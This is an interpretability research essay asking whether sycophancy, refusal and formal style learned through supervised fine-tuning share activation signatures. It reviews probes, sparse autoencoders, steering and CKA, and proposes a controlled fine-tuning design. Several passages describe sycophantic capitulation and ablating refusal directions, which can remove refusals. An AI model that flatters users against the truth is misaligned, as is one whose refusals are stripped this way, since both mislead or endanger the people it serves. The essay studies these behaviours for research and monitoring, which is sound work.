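# Whether behaviours learned in supervised fine-tuning share representational signatures

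## The question and the ideas it needs

Most language models go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a developer takes a model that already produces fluent text and trains it further on example prompts and responses, raising the probability of each response. SFT can teach a model to decline dangerous requests or keep to a house style, but it can also teach flattery or bad advice. Suppose a developer successfully fine-tunes three copies of one open model. The first is trained on conversations in which the assistant agrees with whatever the user believes (which may turn out to be several behaviours rather than one), the second on refusals of harmful requests, and the third on answers in formal prose. The question is what changed inside each copy and whether any of those changes are the same.

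It is not obvious, without looking inside the model, whether the three behaviours share a signature. Their training sets have much in common, since every example is a user's message followed by a tidy reply in an assistant's voice. But agreeing and refusing look like opposites, and formality looks unrelated to both.

### What training changes

SFT minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

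where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ the example response and $\theta$ the model's weights. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it. No term in this formula stands for a behaviour. The loss falls whenever the example responses become likelier for any reason, so the flattering copy also picks up their typical length, layout and opening words. Most of the difficulty of the subject starts here.

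Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token and update it at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector through a linear projection and adds its output back, so the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Below, an activation means the value of this vector at one layer and one token.

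Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged coordinates. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The difference between the activations of two separately pre-trained models therefore means very little. Copies of one model inherit its coordinates, so the example uses a single starting model.

To see what changed, one gives the same prompt $x$ to copy $b$ and to the starting model, subtracts the activations, and averages over $N$ prompts:

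$$\delta_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big(h_b(x) - h_0(x)\big).$$

This average is the fine-tuning shift, and each copy has one such vector per layer. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, for example, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) average over 115 neutral prompts at the last token before the response begins.

The usual way to compare two such vectors is cosine similarity,

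$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. It ignores length. Two random vectors with 1,152 entries, the width of the small open model Gemma 3 1B, typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, though real activations crowd into fewer dimensions and can score higher by accident.

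The choice of vectors to compare matters a lot. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B on different tasks and found cosines of 0.96 or more between activations before and after training. Even a cosine of 0.96 allows a sideways movement of 29% of the activation's length. It also doesn't show whether two copies moved in the same direction, which requires the cosine between their shifts.

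The developer also has a choice of training method. Full fine-tuning lets every entry of a weight matrix move, from $W_0$ to $W_0 + \Delta W$. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes $W_0$ and, in the notation of *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), restricts the change to $\Delta W = \eta BA$, where $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns. At rank 16, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 then has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. For an input $x$ the addition works out as

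$$\eta BAx = \eta \sum_{k=1}^{r} (a_k \cdot x)\, b_k,$$

with $a_k$ the rows of $A$ and $b_k$ the columns of $B$. LoRA thus adds $r$ fixed directions, and only their weights depend on the input. With $r = 1$ there is a single direction, a point that *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) makes about image and video models and that holds for any linear layer.

LoRA and full fine-tuning produce different weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA leaves "intruder dimensions", strong directions in a weight matrix that resemble none of the original ones, while full fine-tuning does not, even when the two models perform equally well. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) links their appearance to the strength of the update. The activations may differ much less than the weights. Nghiem and colleagues found cosines of at least 0.91 between the activation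 shifts from full fine-tuning and from LoRA in their held-out runs on harmful data.

### Directions, features and interventions

A behaviour direction is easy to mistake for a fine-tuning shift. It comes from inside one model. Nghiem and colleagues wrote five system prompts that call for a trait such as sycophancy and five that call for its opposite, paired each with thirty questions, and took the normalised difference between the two average activations:

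$$d = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}\rVert}.$$

A behaviour direction comes from comparing one model's responses to two sets of inputs, while a fine-tuning shift comes from comparing two models on the same inputs. The product $\delta_b \cdot d$ measures how far, if at all, the flattering copy moved along the starting model's sycophancy direction.

A probe is a simple classifier on activations, often of the form $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. If a probe can detect flattery, the activations contain information about flattery, but the model may not use that information.

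A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation into parts that a person may be able to name. In the basic version Chopra describes, an encoder computes $c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat x = M^{\top}c$. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$, and the second term pushes most entries of $c$ to zero. The rebuilt activation is therefore a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. In Chopra's experiments, the dictionary has between 16,384 and 262,144 entries, while each activation has 1,152 numbers.

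Shifts, directions, probes and SAEs only describe. Steering and ablation intervene. With $r$ a direction of length one, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, give the two operations as

$$x' = x + \alpha r \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r.$$

Steering adds the direction to the activation with strength $\alpha$, and ablation removes the activation's component along that direction. If steering increases flattery and ablation eliminates it, the direction has some causal effect on flattery.

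Different directions can have the same effect. Joad and colleagues extracted eleven refusal directions, for cases such as harmful requests, unanswerable questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way.

### Three questions inside "shared signature"

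A signature could mean, first, that a single fine-tune changes the model's activations in much the same way on every input. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, with tasks such as always choosing the risky option or learning a function hidden behind a code name. They recorded what a LoRA in one layer added at forty tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these additions had a cosine close to 1 in absolute value. The LoRA had rank 64, so it could have used 64 directions, but in effect it used one. A fine-tune of that kind comes close to steering. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) likewise observes that a learned steering vector is similar to fine-tuning only a bias, the constant that a layer adds to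 its output.

Whether different data for one behaviour move the model alike is another question, and a yes to the first does not settle it. When Wang and colleagues trained steering vectors directly for one function, with different random seeds and the same task, the vectors had low cosine similarity with each other. Each was constant, and they still disagreed. (Different additions at one layer could have similar effects further up, so this is a warning and not a refutation.)

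The three copies raise the question of whether different behaviours shift the model in similar ways. The answer depends on whether different datasets for the same behaviour produce similar shifts. If the shifts from two refusal datasets differ as much as the shifts from refusal and flattery, a low cosine between refusal and flattery is no evidence about the behaviours.

A little algebra keeps these apart. Write the change in copy $b$ on input $x$ as

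$$h_b(x) - h_0(x) = c + s_b + e_b(x),$$

where $e_b(x)$ averages to zero over inputs. The constant part, $c + s_b$, is the same for every input. It splits into a common part $c$, which recurs whatever behaviour the data teach, and a specific part $s_b$. Asking whether one fine-tune moves all inputs alike is asking whether $e_b(x)$ is small. Asking about different data is asking whether $c + s_b$ stays put when the developer swaps one flattery dataset for another, and asking about different behaviours is asking how large $c$ is beside $s_b$. Nobody can observe $c$ directly. The standard estimate comes from a control fine-tune: a fourth copy, trained in the same way on ordinary answers without any of the behaviours.

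### Three candidate answers

**SFT may make much the same change whatever the data**, by teaching a chat format and an assistant's manner. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis of 2023, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that alignment teaches it which formats to use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, collect three kinds of support for the hypothesis: a model can be adapted with a thousand examples, by training under 1% of its parameters, or sometimes with just a good prompt. Critics had objected to the hypothesis partly because nobody had defined words like "knowledge". Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead use the length of the shortest program that brings a given model to a given score, and find that 151 kilobytes is enough for strong performance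 on some tasks.

But a small change can still differ each time. One vector for a residual stream of 4,096 entries takes about 8 kilobytes at ordinary precision, so 151 kilobytes could hold eighteen unrelated vectors.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, bear more directly on what a generic change might contain. They kept all the layers of an unaligned Llama 2 model fixed and trained only its final projection, the matrix that turns the last activation into token scores, to imitate the chat version. That alone eliminated unsafe and toxic responses on their tests, and recovered on average 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. The words that changed were mostly stylistic, and the unaligned and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of a response. Changing the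 final projection does not alter the residual stream for a given input, so the experiment shows how small a change can imitate the chat model, but not what the real training did to its activations.

**A separate change per behaviour.** Chopra trained four copies of a model, one each on logical inference, arithmetic, refusal and calling software tools. The SAE features that changed differed by task and layer, and refusal training disproportionately affected early layers. This fits the idea that each behaviour has its own mechanism, but the tasks also differ in subject and format, and some unrelated features changed across tasks. Chopra also subtracted the average shift before looking for the main directions of change, which removes any constant shift, where a component common to the behaviours would appear.

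In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, captured 70% of the variation among roles. The dimension that captured the most had roles such as bard and ghost at one end and reviewer and consultant at the other, with the default assistant almost at the consultant end. In Gemma 2 27B, the second dimension ran from informal to systematic, and one might expect the formal copy to move along it. The pre-trained version of that model had nearly identical dimensions, so post-training did not create them.

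In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this picture to training. They claim that training on an example response should make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response. They use this idea to explain emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. They also concede that current tools may find old, reused features more easily than new ones, which would bias the evidence in their favour. Lu and colleagues found their axes by prompting, so the existence of those axes does not establish that fine-tuning moves a model along them.

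| Candidate | Shifts for different behaviours | Control fine-tune | Steering and ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly generic change | High cosine; little remains without the common part | Shifts the same way, about as far | Affect format and manner more than the behaviour |
| Separate change per behaviour | Cosine near zero without the common part | Lacks the specific parts | Affect one behaviour and leave the others alone |
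| A few broad axes | High cosine for traits that go together, negative for opposites | Moves little along the axes, if its data suggest no particular character | Affect several behaviours at once |

Generic change and broad axes are the hardest pair to tell apart, because a cosine of 0.8 between the copy trained to flatter and the copy trained to refuse would be consistent with both. The control fine-tune has to distinguish them, but it can fail. In two of the four main models of Nghiem and colleagues, harmless mathematics training moved the model in the same direction across seven traits as training on bad medical advice did, though less far. That direction could be generic, or worked mathematics solutions could imply a certain kind of speaker, in which case no control is quite neutral. The candidate explanations can also hold together. Within refusal alone, Joad and colleagues found a core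 of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail particular to each.

The work a developer needs to do after training depends on which candidate is right. If the change is mostly generic, a monitor that flags large shifts will flag every fine-tune, harmless or not, and removing the common part will damage the assistant's manner without correcting an unwanted behaviour. If the changes are separate, the developer could remove one behaviour at a time, but would need a separate detector for every behaviour they thought to look for. If the changes lie along broad axes, a few measurements could cover many behaviours, including some that nobody had listed, but a developer who trained for warmth or formality would have to check what else had changed with it.

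## Choosing the behaviours and training comparable models

Before training, the developer has to decide what counts as one behaviour. Sycophancy is a name for patterns that people notice in transcripts, and a model need not have a single mechanism behind them. If the copy trained to flatter learns two behaviours, its fine-tuning shift is a sum of two vectors, and the cosine between that sum and another copy's shift is hard to interpret. It therefore makes sense to examine the starting model first, using behaviour directions, probes and steering. Fine-tuning may not use the structure this finds, but the check can reveal that a planned dataset mixes behaviours the model already represents separately.

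### How many things is sycophancy?

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. Let $c$ be the user's claim, $y^*$ the true answer and $y$ the model's answer. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a false claim, so $y = c \neq y^*$. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true claim, so $y = c = y^*$. Sycophantic praise is flattery aimed at the user, whatever the answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts as test items, and varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently. They kept only items that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, since otherwise it might repeat a false claim out of ignorance rather than deference. They then computed a direction for each behaviour from activations at the end of the sentence.

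They scored the directions by AUROC, the probability that a random example of the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). In the open model Qwen3-30B, the early layers separated agreement from disagreement but hardly separated the two kinds of agreement, whose directions had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. By layer 25 the cosine was about 0.07, and in layers 20 to 30 the AUROC was above 0.97. The praise direction was nearly at right angles to both throughout.

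The steering results were similar. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the most affected other behaviour by 1.0 point. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and the most affected other behaviour by 7.9.

But for the two kinds of agreement, this test was too easy to pass. The unsteered model agreed with practically every true claim and practically no false one. Imagine a direction for agreement in general. Adding it would raise agreement with false claims, and could not raise agreement with true claims because that was already at its maximum. Subtracting it would lower agreement with true claims and leave the other rate at zero. These are the two interventions that Vennemeyer and colleagues ran, so one general direction could have produced what looks like two independent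 ones. (The result for praise escapes this objection, because praise had room to rise when they steered agreement and it hardly did.)

A harder test used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, which gave steering more room to change the model's behaviour. Without steering, the model agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time and with true claims 6.2% of the time. Steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed anything else. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9. The two kinds of agreement therefore seem partly separate, though much less cleanly than the first experiment suggests.

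*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether steering with a sycophancy direction also reduces honest agreement. On each of 25 topics, a user asserted one side to Llama 3 8B and, in a separate conversation, the opposite side. On seven topics, such as cats against dogs, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Buchan subtracted the average activations before agreement from those before disagreement, and added the result to the model's activations during generation. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%, from a baseline of 93%. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%, from a baseline of 96%.

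The activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in different subspaces, with a similarity of 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. But the steering direction projected equally onto both, and Buchan concludes that steering may not be able to exploit a distinction that can be read from activations. This is less at odds with Vennemeyer and colleagues than it sounds, because Buchan's direction pooled every sort of agreement, so nothing in its construction favoured one sort over another. A fine-tuning set could have the same fault. If its examples have only agreement in common, the fine-tuned copy may learn to agree more in general, and only a test on true claims and on both sides of an opinion would show what it learned.

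Agreement may come in different kinds. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguished giving in on facts from giving in on opinions. In their factual conversations, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user pushes back. In the opinion conversations, the assistant starts from a neutral position. For each model and kind of conversation, they collected 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic endings, balanced their average length, and trained probes on activations at the final token. They then tested each probe on the other kind of conversation. The table gives the average AUROC over five seeds.

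| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The steering results matched the probe results. In Gemma, the steering vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11. The factual vector changed Llama's factual sycophancy by 22 points, while the opinion vector changed it by only 11. The opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual vector changed it by only 19.

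Baez and colleagues concede that the two sets of conversations may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, and the assistant's first turn does differ. But both models were given conversations built in the same way, so a flaw in the construction alone would not explain why Gemma treats the two kinds of sycophancy as nearly the same and Llama does not. I think this difference between the models is the most useful result for planning an experiment, because a dataset that mixes facts and opinions could teach one behaviour to one model and two to another.

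### What a clean separation is worth

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, proposed dividing agreement by motive. They wrote system prompts for three personas, who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and ran Gemma 2 9B on 948 social situations under each persona and under a neutral prompt. For a given situation, activations under different personas had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so they subtracted the neutral activation and studied the remainder. Clustering without labels recovered the four conditions perfectly. Another language model, given only the replies, picked the right condition out of five 57.8% of the time, against 20% by chance, but it identified the conflict-avoiding replies only 18.7% of the time.

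The system prompts could explain the perfect score on activations and the mediocre one on outputs just as well as hidden structure could. Each persona's instructions were the same in all 948 situations and stayed in the model's context throughout, so activations would differ consistently between conditions whatever the model did with the instructions. Activations under three system prompts that named three different cities would presumably form perfect clusters too, but that would not be evidence of three mechanisms.

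Jain and colleagues anticipated part of this worry. They wrote 80 more scenarios without a persona, in which the pressure came from the situation, such as a vulnerable friend, a possible promotion or an angry colleague. Newly trained probes separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. This result has the same problem, since scenarios about vulnerable friends and angry colleagues also differ in their text.

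In the transfer test, a layer-22 probe trained on the persona prompts classified 45% of the persona-free scenarios correctly, where chance is 33%. The persona prompts had shifted all the activations by an offset unrelated to the mode. After Jain and colleagues standardised each set using its own mean and variance, the same probe reached 81.7%, or 49 of 60 scenarios. Layer 22 was the best of six layers, and the others reached 45% to 65%. So something carries over between the two ways of inducing a mode, though it may only be vocabulary for warmth, ambition and threat. Jain and colleagues also find that all three modes share a dominant direction, and they have not shown that steering can turn one mode into another. Until someone does, I would treat the modes as one behaviour when choosing training data.

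*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) shows most clearly how a separation can mislead. Aamir and Bin Adil asked Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions and then challenged their answers. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, respectively. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction in the activations just before the second answer that distinguished the cases where the model switched from those where it kept its answer.

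In a pilot with 52 cases in Qwen, the direction scored an AUROC of 0.81. But each activation had about thirty times as many entries as there were cases, and in that many dimensions a difference of averages can separate the points used to compute it under almost any labelling. Scoring on held-out questions gave 0.53. The full data gave 0.58 in Qwen, barely above what shuffled labels produce, and 0.55 in Llama, no better than shuffled labels. Both are well short of the 0.70 threshold set in advance. The same procedure separated prompts that contained a challenge from prompts that did not with an AUROC of 1.000, so a consistent difference in the text is enough to produce a perfect score.

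Baez and colleagues got 0.9 and above for something very similar, perhaps entirely because their models were much larger. But they also read the activations at the end of the reply, when the model had already written that the user was right, so a probe could detect the text of the capitulation. Vennemeyer and colleagues also read at the end. Buchan read before the reply began and got an AUROC of 0.81 for agreement on unseen topics, so a probe at the earlier position can still detect agreement in a model of 8 billion parameters.

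Independent steering is stronger evidence than separation, because it requires the later layers to respond differently to the two directions. But both behaviours need room to rise and fall, as the first experiment of Vennemeyer and colleagues illustrates. A direction that detects a behaviour well may also steer it badly. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared several ways of finding a direction in Llama 3.1 8B. The best detector was not the best at steering for any of their three behaviours, though they never tried steering with the best sycophancy detector. Sycophancy was easiest to detect at layer 19 and easiest to steer at layers 6 to 10. Steering can also make the model incoherent. In the same experiments, the one setting that raised judged sycophancy to 9.7 out of 10 lowered coherence to 2.9.

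This evidence supports training the flattering copy of the model only to agree with false factual claims. Its training data should exclude praise, and opinions should either be left out too or used to train a separate copy.

### Refusal and style

Research on refusal has followed a similar course. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Arditi and colleagues claimed in 2024 that a single direction governs refusal in models trained to be safe. Later work still holds that directions matter but no longer claims that there is only one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction affects refusal. Also in 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that a model can recognise a request as harmful without declining it.

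The eleven refusal directions of Joad and colleagues fall into two rough groups by similarity, one for refusals on grounds of safety or policy and one for refusals because a request is incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Interfering with the safety direction left many refusals in the second group in place. "Refusal" is therefore about as loose a term as "sycophancy", but the kinds of refusal differ mainly in how the model declines, and steering has nearly the same effect on the refusal rate for each. A developer who picks one kind of refusal, and says which, probably loses less than one who picks one kind of sycophancy.

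The distinction Zhao and colleagues draw affects the choice of training data. If the refusing copy is trained on harmful requests and the control on harmless ones, the difference between them includes how the model processes harmful text, regardless of whether it refuses.

Style is the least studied of the three and probably the least unified. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) sampled 30 replies to a single prompt, averaged the activations over each reply, and extracted the two directions along which the averages varied most. They then generated text by steering towards both ends of each direction, and a language model named the direction from that text. Over 20 prompts in Qwen3.5 4B, 72.8% of the names, such as formality or sarcasm, matched a stylistic control that people had independently asked for. The matching was lenient, so "snarkiness" could count as "sarcasm".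 82.5% of the directions recurred across nine repetitions.

When Mallavarapu and Gu analysed only the text of the replies, the match fell to 38.4%, and the main directions mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary. In DeepSeek 7B, the match was only 35.3% even with the activations, because structure and formatting dominated the variation. If a training set made replies longer and full of headings as well as formal, nobody could attribute the resulting shift to formality.

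There is very little evidence on verbosity. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports directions that control how long a model reasons, and finds them active as soon as the model has read the question. Reasoning length is not the same as wordiness in a reply, but the result is a reason to expect that length can have its own direction, so I would match length across datasets. For the style copy, I would choose register (formal versus everyday prose) and hold length and layout fixed. The role dimensions of Lu and colleagues give some support for register as a broad axis.

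### Making the runs comparable

With the behaviours chosen, the developer has to make sure that the copies differ in behaviour and as little else as possible. The algebra of the previous section needs one more term. For training run $i$ on behaviour $b$, write

$$\delta_{b,i} = c + s_b + n_{b,i},$$

where $c$ and $s_b$ are the common and specific parts as before, and $n_{b,i}$ stands for the accidents of that run, such as the order of the examples and the random initial weights of the LoRA. Each design rule protects one of these terms.

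All copies must start from the same model, so that they share its coordinates. An instruction-tuned starting model is probably the better choice, because it already uses the chat format and $c$ should be smaller. But it also already has some of the behaviours. If it refuses nearly every harmful request before training, then training it to refuse them may change little.

The prompts should be the same too, with only the completions changed. Otherwise differences in subject matter end up in $s_b$, as they may have in Chopra's four copies. Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, which they took from Vennemeyer and colleagues, are a good model for this. A professor states a belief, and the sycophantic and candid examples share that message and differ only in the reply. In 29% of the candid examples the professor was right and the assistant agreed, so agreement alone does not mark an example as sycophantic.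 (Even so, Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether their probe was just detecting replies that echo the user.)

To use one set of prompts for all three behaviours, the developer needs questions that allow sensible sycophantic, refusing and formal replies. Suppose a user writes, "I think the Danube flows into the Baltic. Where does it end?" The sycophantic reply confirms the Baltic. The refusing reply politely declines to answer. The formal reply states that the Danube discharges into the Black Sea, and the control reply says the same in everyday words. Half of the prompts should contain true claims, and on those the sycophantic copy and the control train on identical replies.

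This makes the refusing copy decline harmless questions, which is not what safety training is meant to teach. But the obvious control for a copy trained to refuse harmful requests is one trained to answer them, which would require harmful training data. Some researchers have trained matched benign and dangerous runs, which are covered in the comparison across behaviours. Refusals also tend to be short and repetitive, and if they all open with the same five words, the copy may learn little else. The developer should therefore vary their wording and pad them to the length of the other replies.

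The training objective, the optimiser, the LoRA rank and the layers LoRA is applied to should be the same for every model. Changing the objective may itself alter how a model refuses, as the causal tests will show.

Seeds are where I expect most people to economise, and they shouldn't, given how much the steering vectors of Wang and colleagues varied with the seed. The agreement between seeds limits how similar two behaviours can look. If the accidents of training are unrelated to each other and to everything else, and two runs of behaviour $b$ have a typical cosine of $r_b$, then

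$$\cos(\delta_{b,i}, \delta_{b',j}) \approx \rho\,\sqrt{r_b\, r_{b'}},$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine that the two behaviours would have without accidents. Suppose runs of the same behaviour agree at 0.5, and runs of different behaviours at 0.4. The second number looks low, but $\rho$ is 0.8. With a single run per behaviour, the developer would report 0.4 and draw the wrong conclusion.

Another reason to train the control with several seeds is that subtracting the same control run from two shifts can make unrelated behaviours look similar. Suppose neither flattery nor refusal training produces a behaviour-specific shift. After subtraction, the remainders are $n_b - n_0$ and $n_{b'} - n_0$, where $n_b$, $n_{b'}$ and $n_0$ are the random variation in the flattery, refusal and control runs. If these variations are of similar size, the cosine between the remainders is about 0.5. The developer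 can avoid this by giving each behaviour its own control runs. Averaging over more runs doesn't help if the behaviours and the control have equally many.

A control of ordinary answers doesn't isolate deference, either. When the user's claim is false, the sycophantic copy learns to give wrong answers as well as to agree, and both could contribute to $s_b$. One possible remedy is to train another copy on replies that contradict the user and are also wrong, one of the categories in the grid that Vennemeyer and colleagues used. From replies such as "the Danube ends in the North Sea", that copy learns to give wrong answers without learning to defer.

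The copies should also have learned their behaviours about equally well. If $c$ and the specific parts are at right angles to one another and each has length 1, two raw shifts have a cosine of 0.5. If further training doubles only the specific parts, the cosine drops to 0.2. Two behaviours can therefore look more distinct merely because both copies were trained for longer. Bajwa and Poesio address the corresponding problem in steering by scaling each direction so that one unit moves the average example without the behaviour to the average example with it. For fine-tuning, the developer can save checkpoints, pick the first at which each copy shows its behaviour on, say, 80% of held-out prompts, and use a control trained for the same number of steps.

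There is no common scale for comparing 80% refusals with 80% formal replies. The only way around this that I can see is to repeat the comparison at another level, perhaps 50%, and check whether the answer changes.

Measured rates of capitulation depend on how replies are scored and how the pressure is worded. Aamir and Bin Adil found that searching replies for the correct answer understated capitulation by 18 points in one model and 24 in the other, because a model that gives way often mentions the answer it is abandoning. They instead used a language model as judge, and separately counted cases where the tested model withdrew its answer without giving another. Asking "Are you sure?" overturned 49.7% of Qwen's correct answers and 37.8% of Llama's, while an emotional appeal overturned 37.7% of Qwen's and 52.4% of Llama's. A test with only one kind of pressure could therefore make equally sycophantic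 copies look unequal.

Finally, the developer should measure every copy's shift on the same neutral prompts, none of which should appear in the training data. The natural place to read the activations is just before the reply, where all copies have seen identical text. The developer can also read them later by feeding every copy the same reply. A copy that has learned to flatter only users who state a belief might show little shift on neutral prompts, so it makes sense to add a second set in which users state beliefs. The developer should average the two sets separately.

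The design below uses two sets of prompts, one on general knowledge and one on arithmetic, so the developer can also test whether different data for the same behaviour lead to the same shift. Each behaviour gets three seeds per set, which gives three pairs of runs within a set and nine pairs across the two. The ordinary control gets six seeds per set, two for each behaviour. Adding opinion sycophancy would require six more runs and four more controls. Repeating everything in a second family of models would double the total to 72. I would make that extension first, because Gemma and Llama behaved so differently in Baez and colleagues' study.

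| Copy | Reply to the shared prompts | Check on held-out prompts | Runs (sets × seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Accepts the user's claim, true or false, without praise | Agreement with false claims under several kinds of pressure; agreement with both sides of an opinion | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Refusal | Politely declines, in varied words and at matched length | Refusal of ordinary questions, and separately of harmful ones | 2 × 3 = 6 |
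| Style | Correct answer in formal prose, with length and layout as in the control | Judged formality; length and layout unchanged | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Ordinary control | Correct answer in everyday prose | No rise in any of the three behaviours | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Wrong-answer control | Agrees with true claims; answers false ones with a different falsehood | Wrong answers without agreement | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Total | | | 36 |

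## Measuring what fine-tuning changed

The 36 runs give the developer 36 fine-tuned models to compare with one starting model. About half a dozen measures of the difference are available, and they can give very different results. In Chopra's study of Gemma 3 1B, one layer of one fine-tuned model had a similarity to the original of 0.96 by one measure and 0.56 by another. The developer has to know what each measure is sensitive to before using it to compare behaviours.

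### Similarity before and after

The simplest measure is the cosine between the two models' activations at the same token, averaged over the $T_j$ tokens of each example and then over $N$ examples:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{p}\cos\big(h_0(x_j,p),\,h_b(x_j,p)\big).$$

Chopra used full fine-tuning to train four copies, one each on MultiNLI for logical inference, GSM8K for arithmetic, WildJailbreak for refusal, and a fourth dataset for tool calling. The tool-calling copy was trained on only 50 examples, and the others on 2,000 each. The lowest cosine at the end of training was 0.960, at layer 22 of 26 in the MultiNLI copy. After refusal training, the cosine was 0.998 at layer 7 and 0.980 at layer 22.

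Fine-tuning could produce these numbers even if it changed the activations substantially. Suppose every activation is the sum of a fixed vector of length 5 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 1 that depends on the token. If fine-tuning replaced every token-dependent part with one at right angles to the old one, none of the original token-dependent content would survive, but the cosine would still be 25/26, or 0.96. Real activations seem to have a large fixed part, which is probably why the persona prompts of Jain and colleagues produced activations with cosines of about 0.99.

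Raw cosine is still useful for tracking how far a model has moved, though it cannot show whether two copies moved in the same direction. A cosine of $q$ means a sideways movement of $\sqrt{1-q^2}$ times the activation's length, so refusal training moved layer 7 by about 6% and layer 22 by about 20%. The first 400 examples account for 18 of the 20 percentage points at layer 22.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange a set of inputs. Stack the starting model's activations on $N$ inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the copy's activations as the rows of $Y$, and subtract from each matrix its average row. The linear version is then

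$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the inputs have the same pattern of inner products in both models, up to an overall scale. Rotating one model's activations does not change it, so it can compare models that have different coordinates.

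A serious drawback of using CKA to compare copies of one model is that it does not detect constant shifts. CKA subtracts the average row, so if fine-tuning only added the same vector to every activation, CKA would be exactly 1 however long that vector was. In the notation of the first section, CKA depends on $e_b(x)$ but not on $c+s_b$.

Even when CKA registers a change, it reveals little about how the change affects what the model can do. Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, fine-tuned a text-embedding model for search in two ways on the same corpus. Both versions had a CKA of about 0.83. One was trained with a contrastive objective, and its search quality stayed within the original model's margin of error. The other was trained to fill in masked words, and its score fell by 10.2 points on one search benchmark and 12.7 on another. This was one small embedding model,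 but it is enough to show that equal CKA does not imply equal effect.

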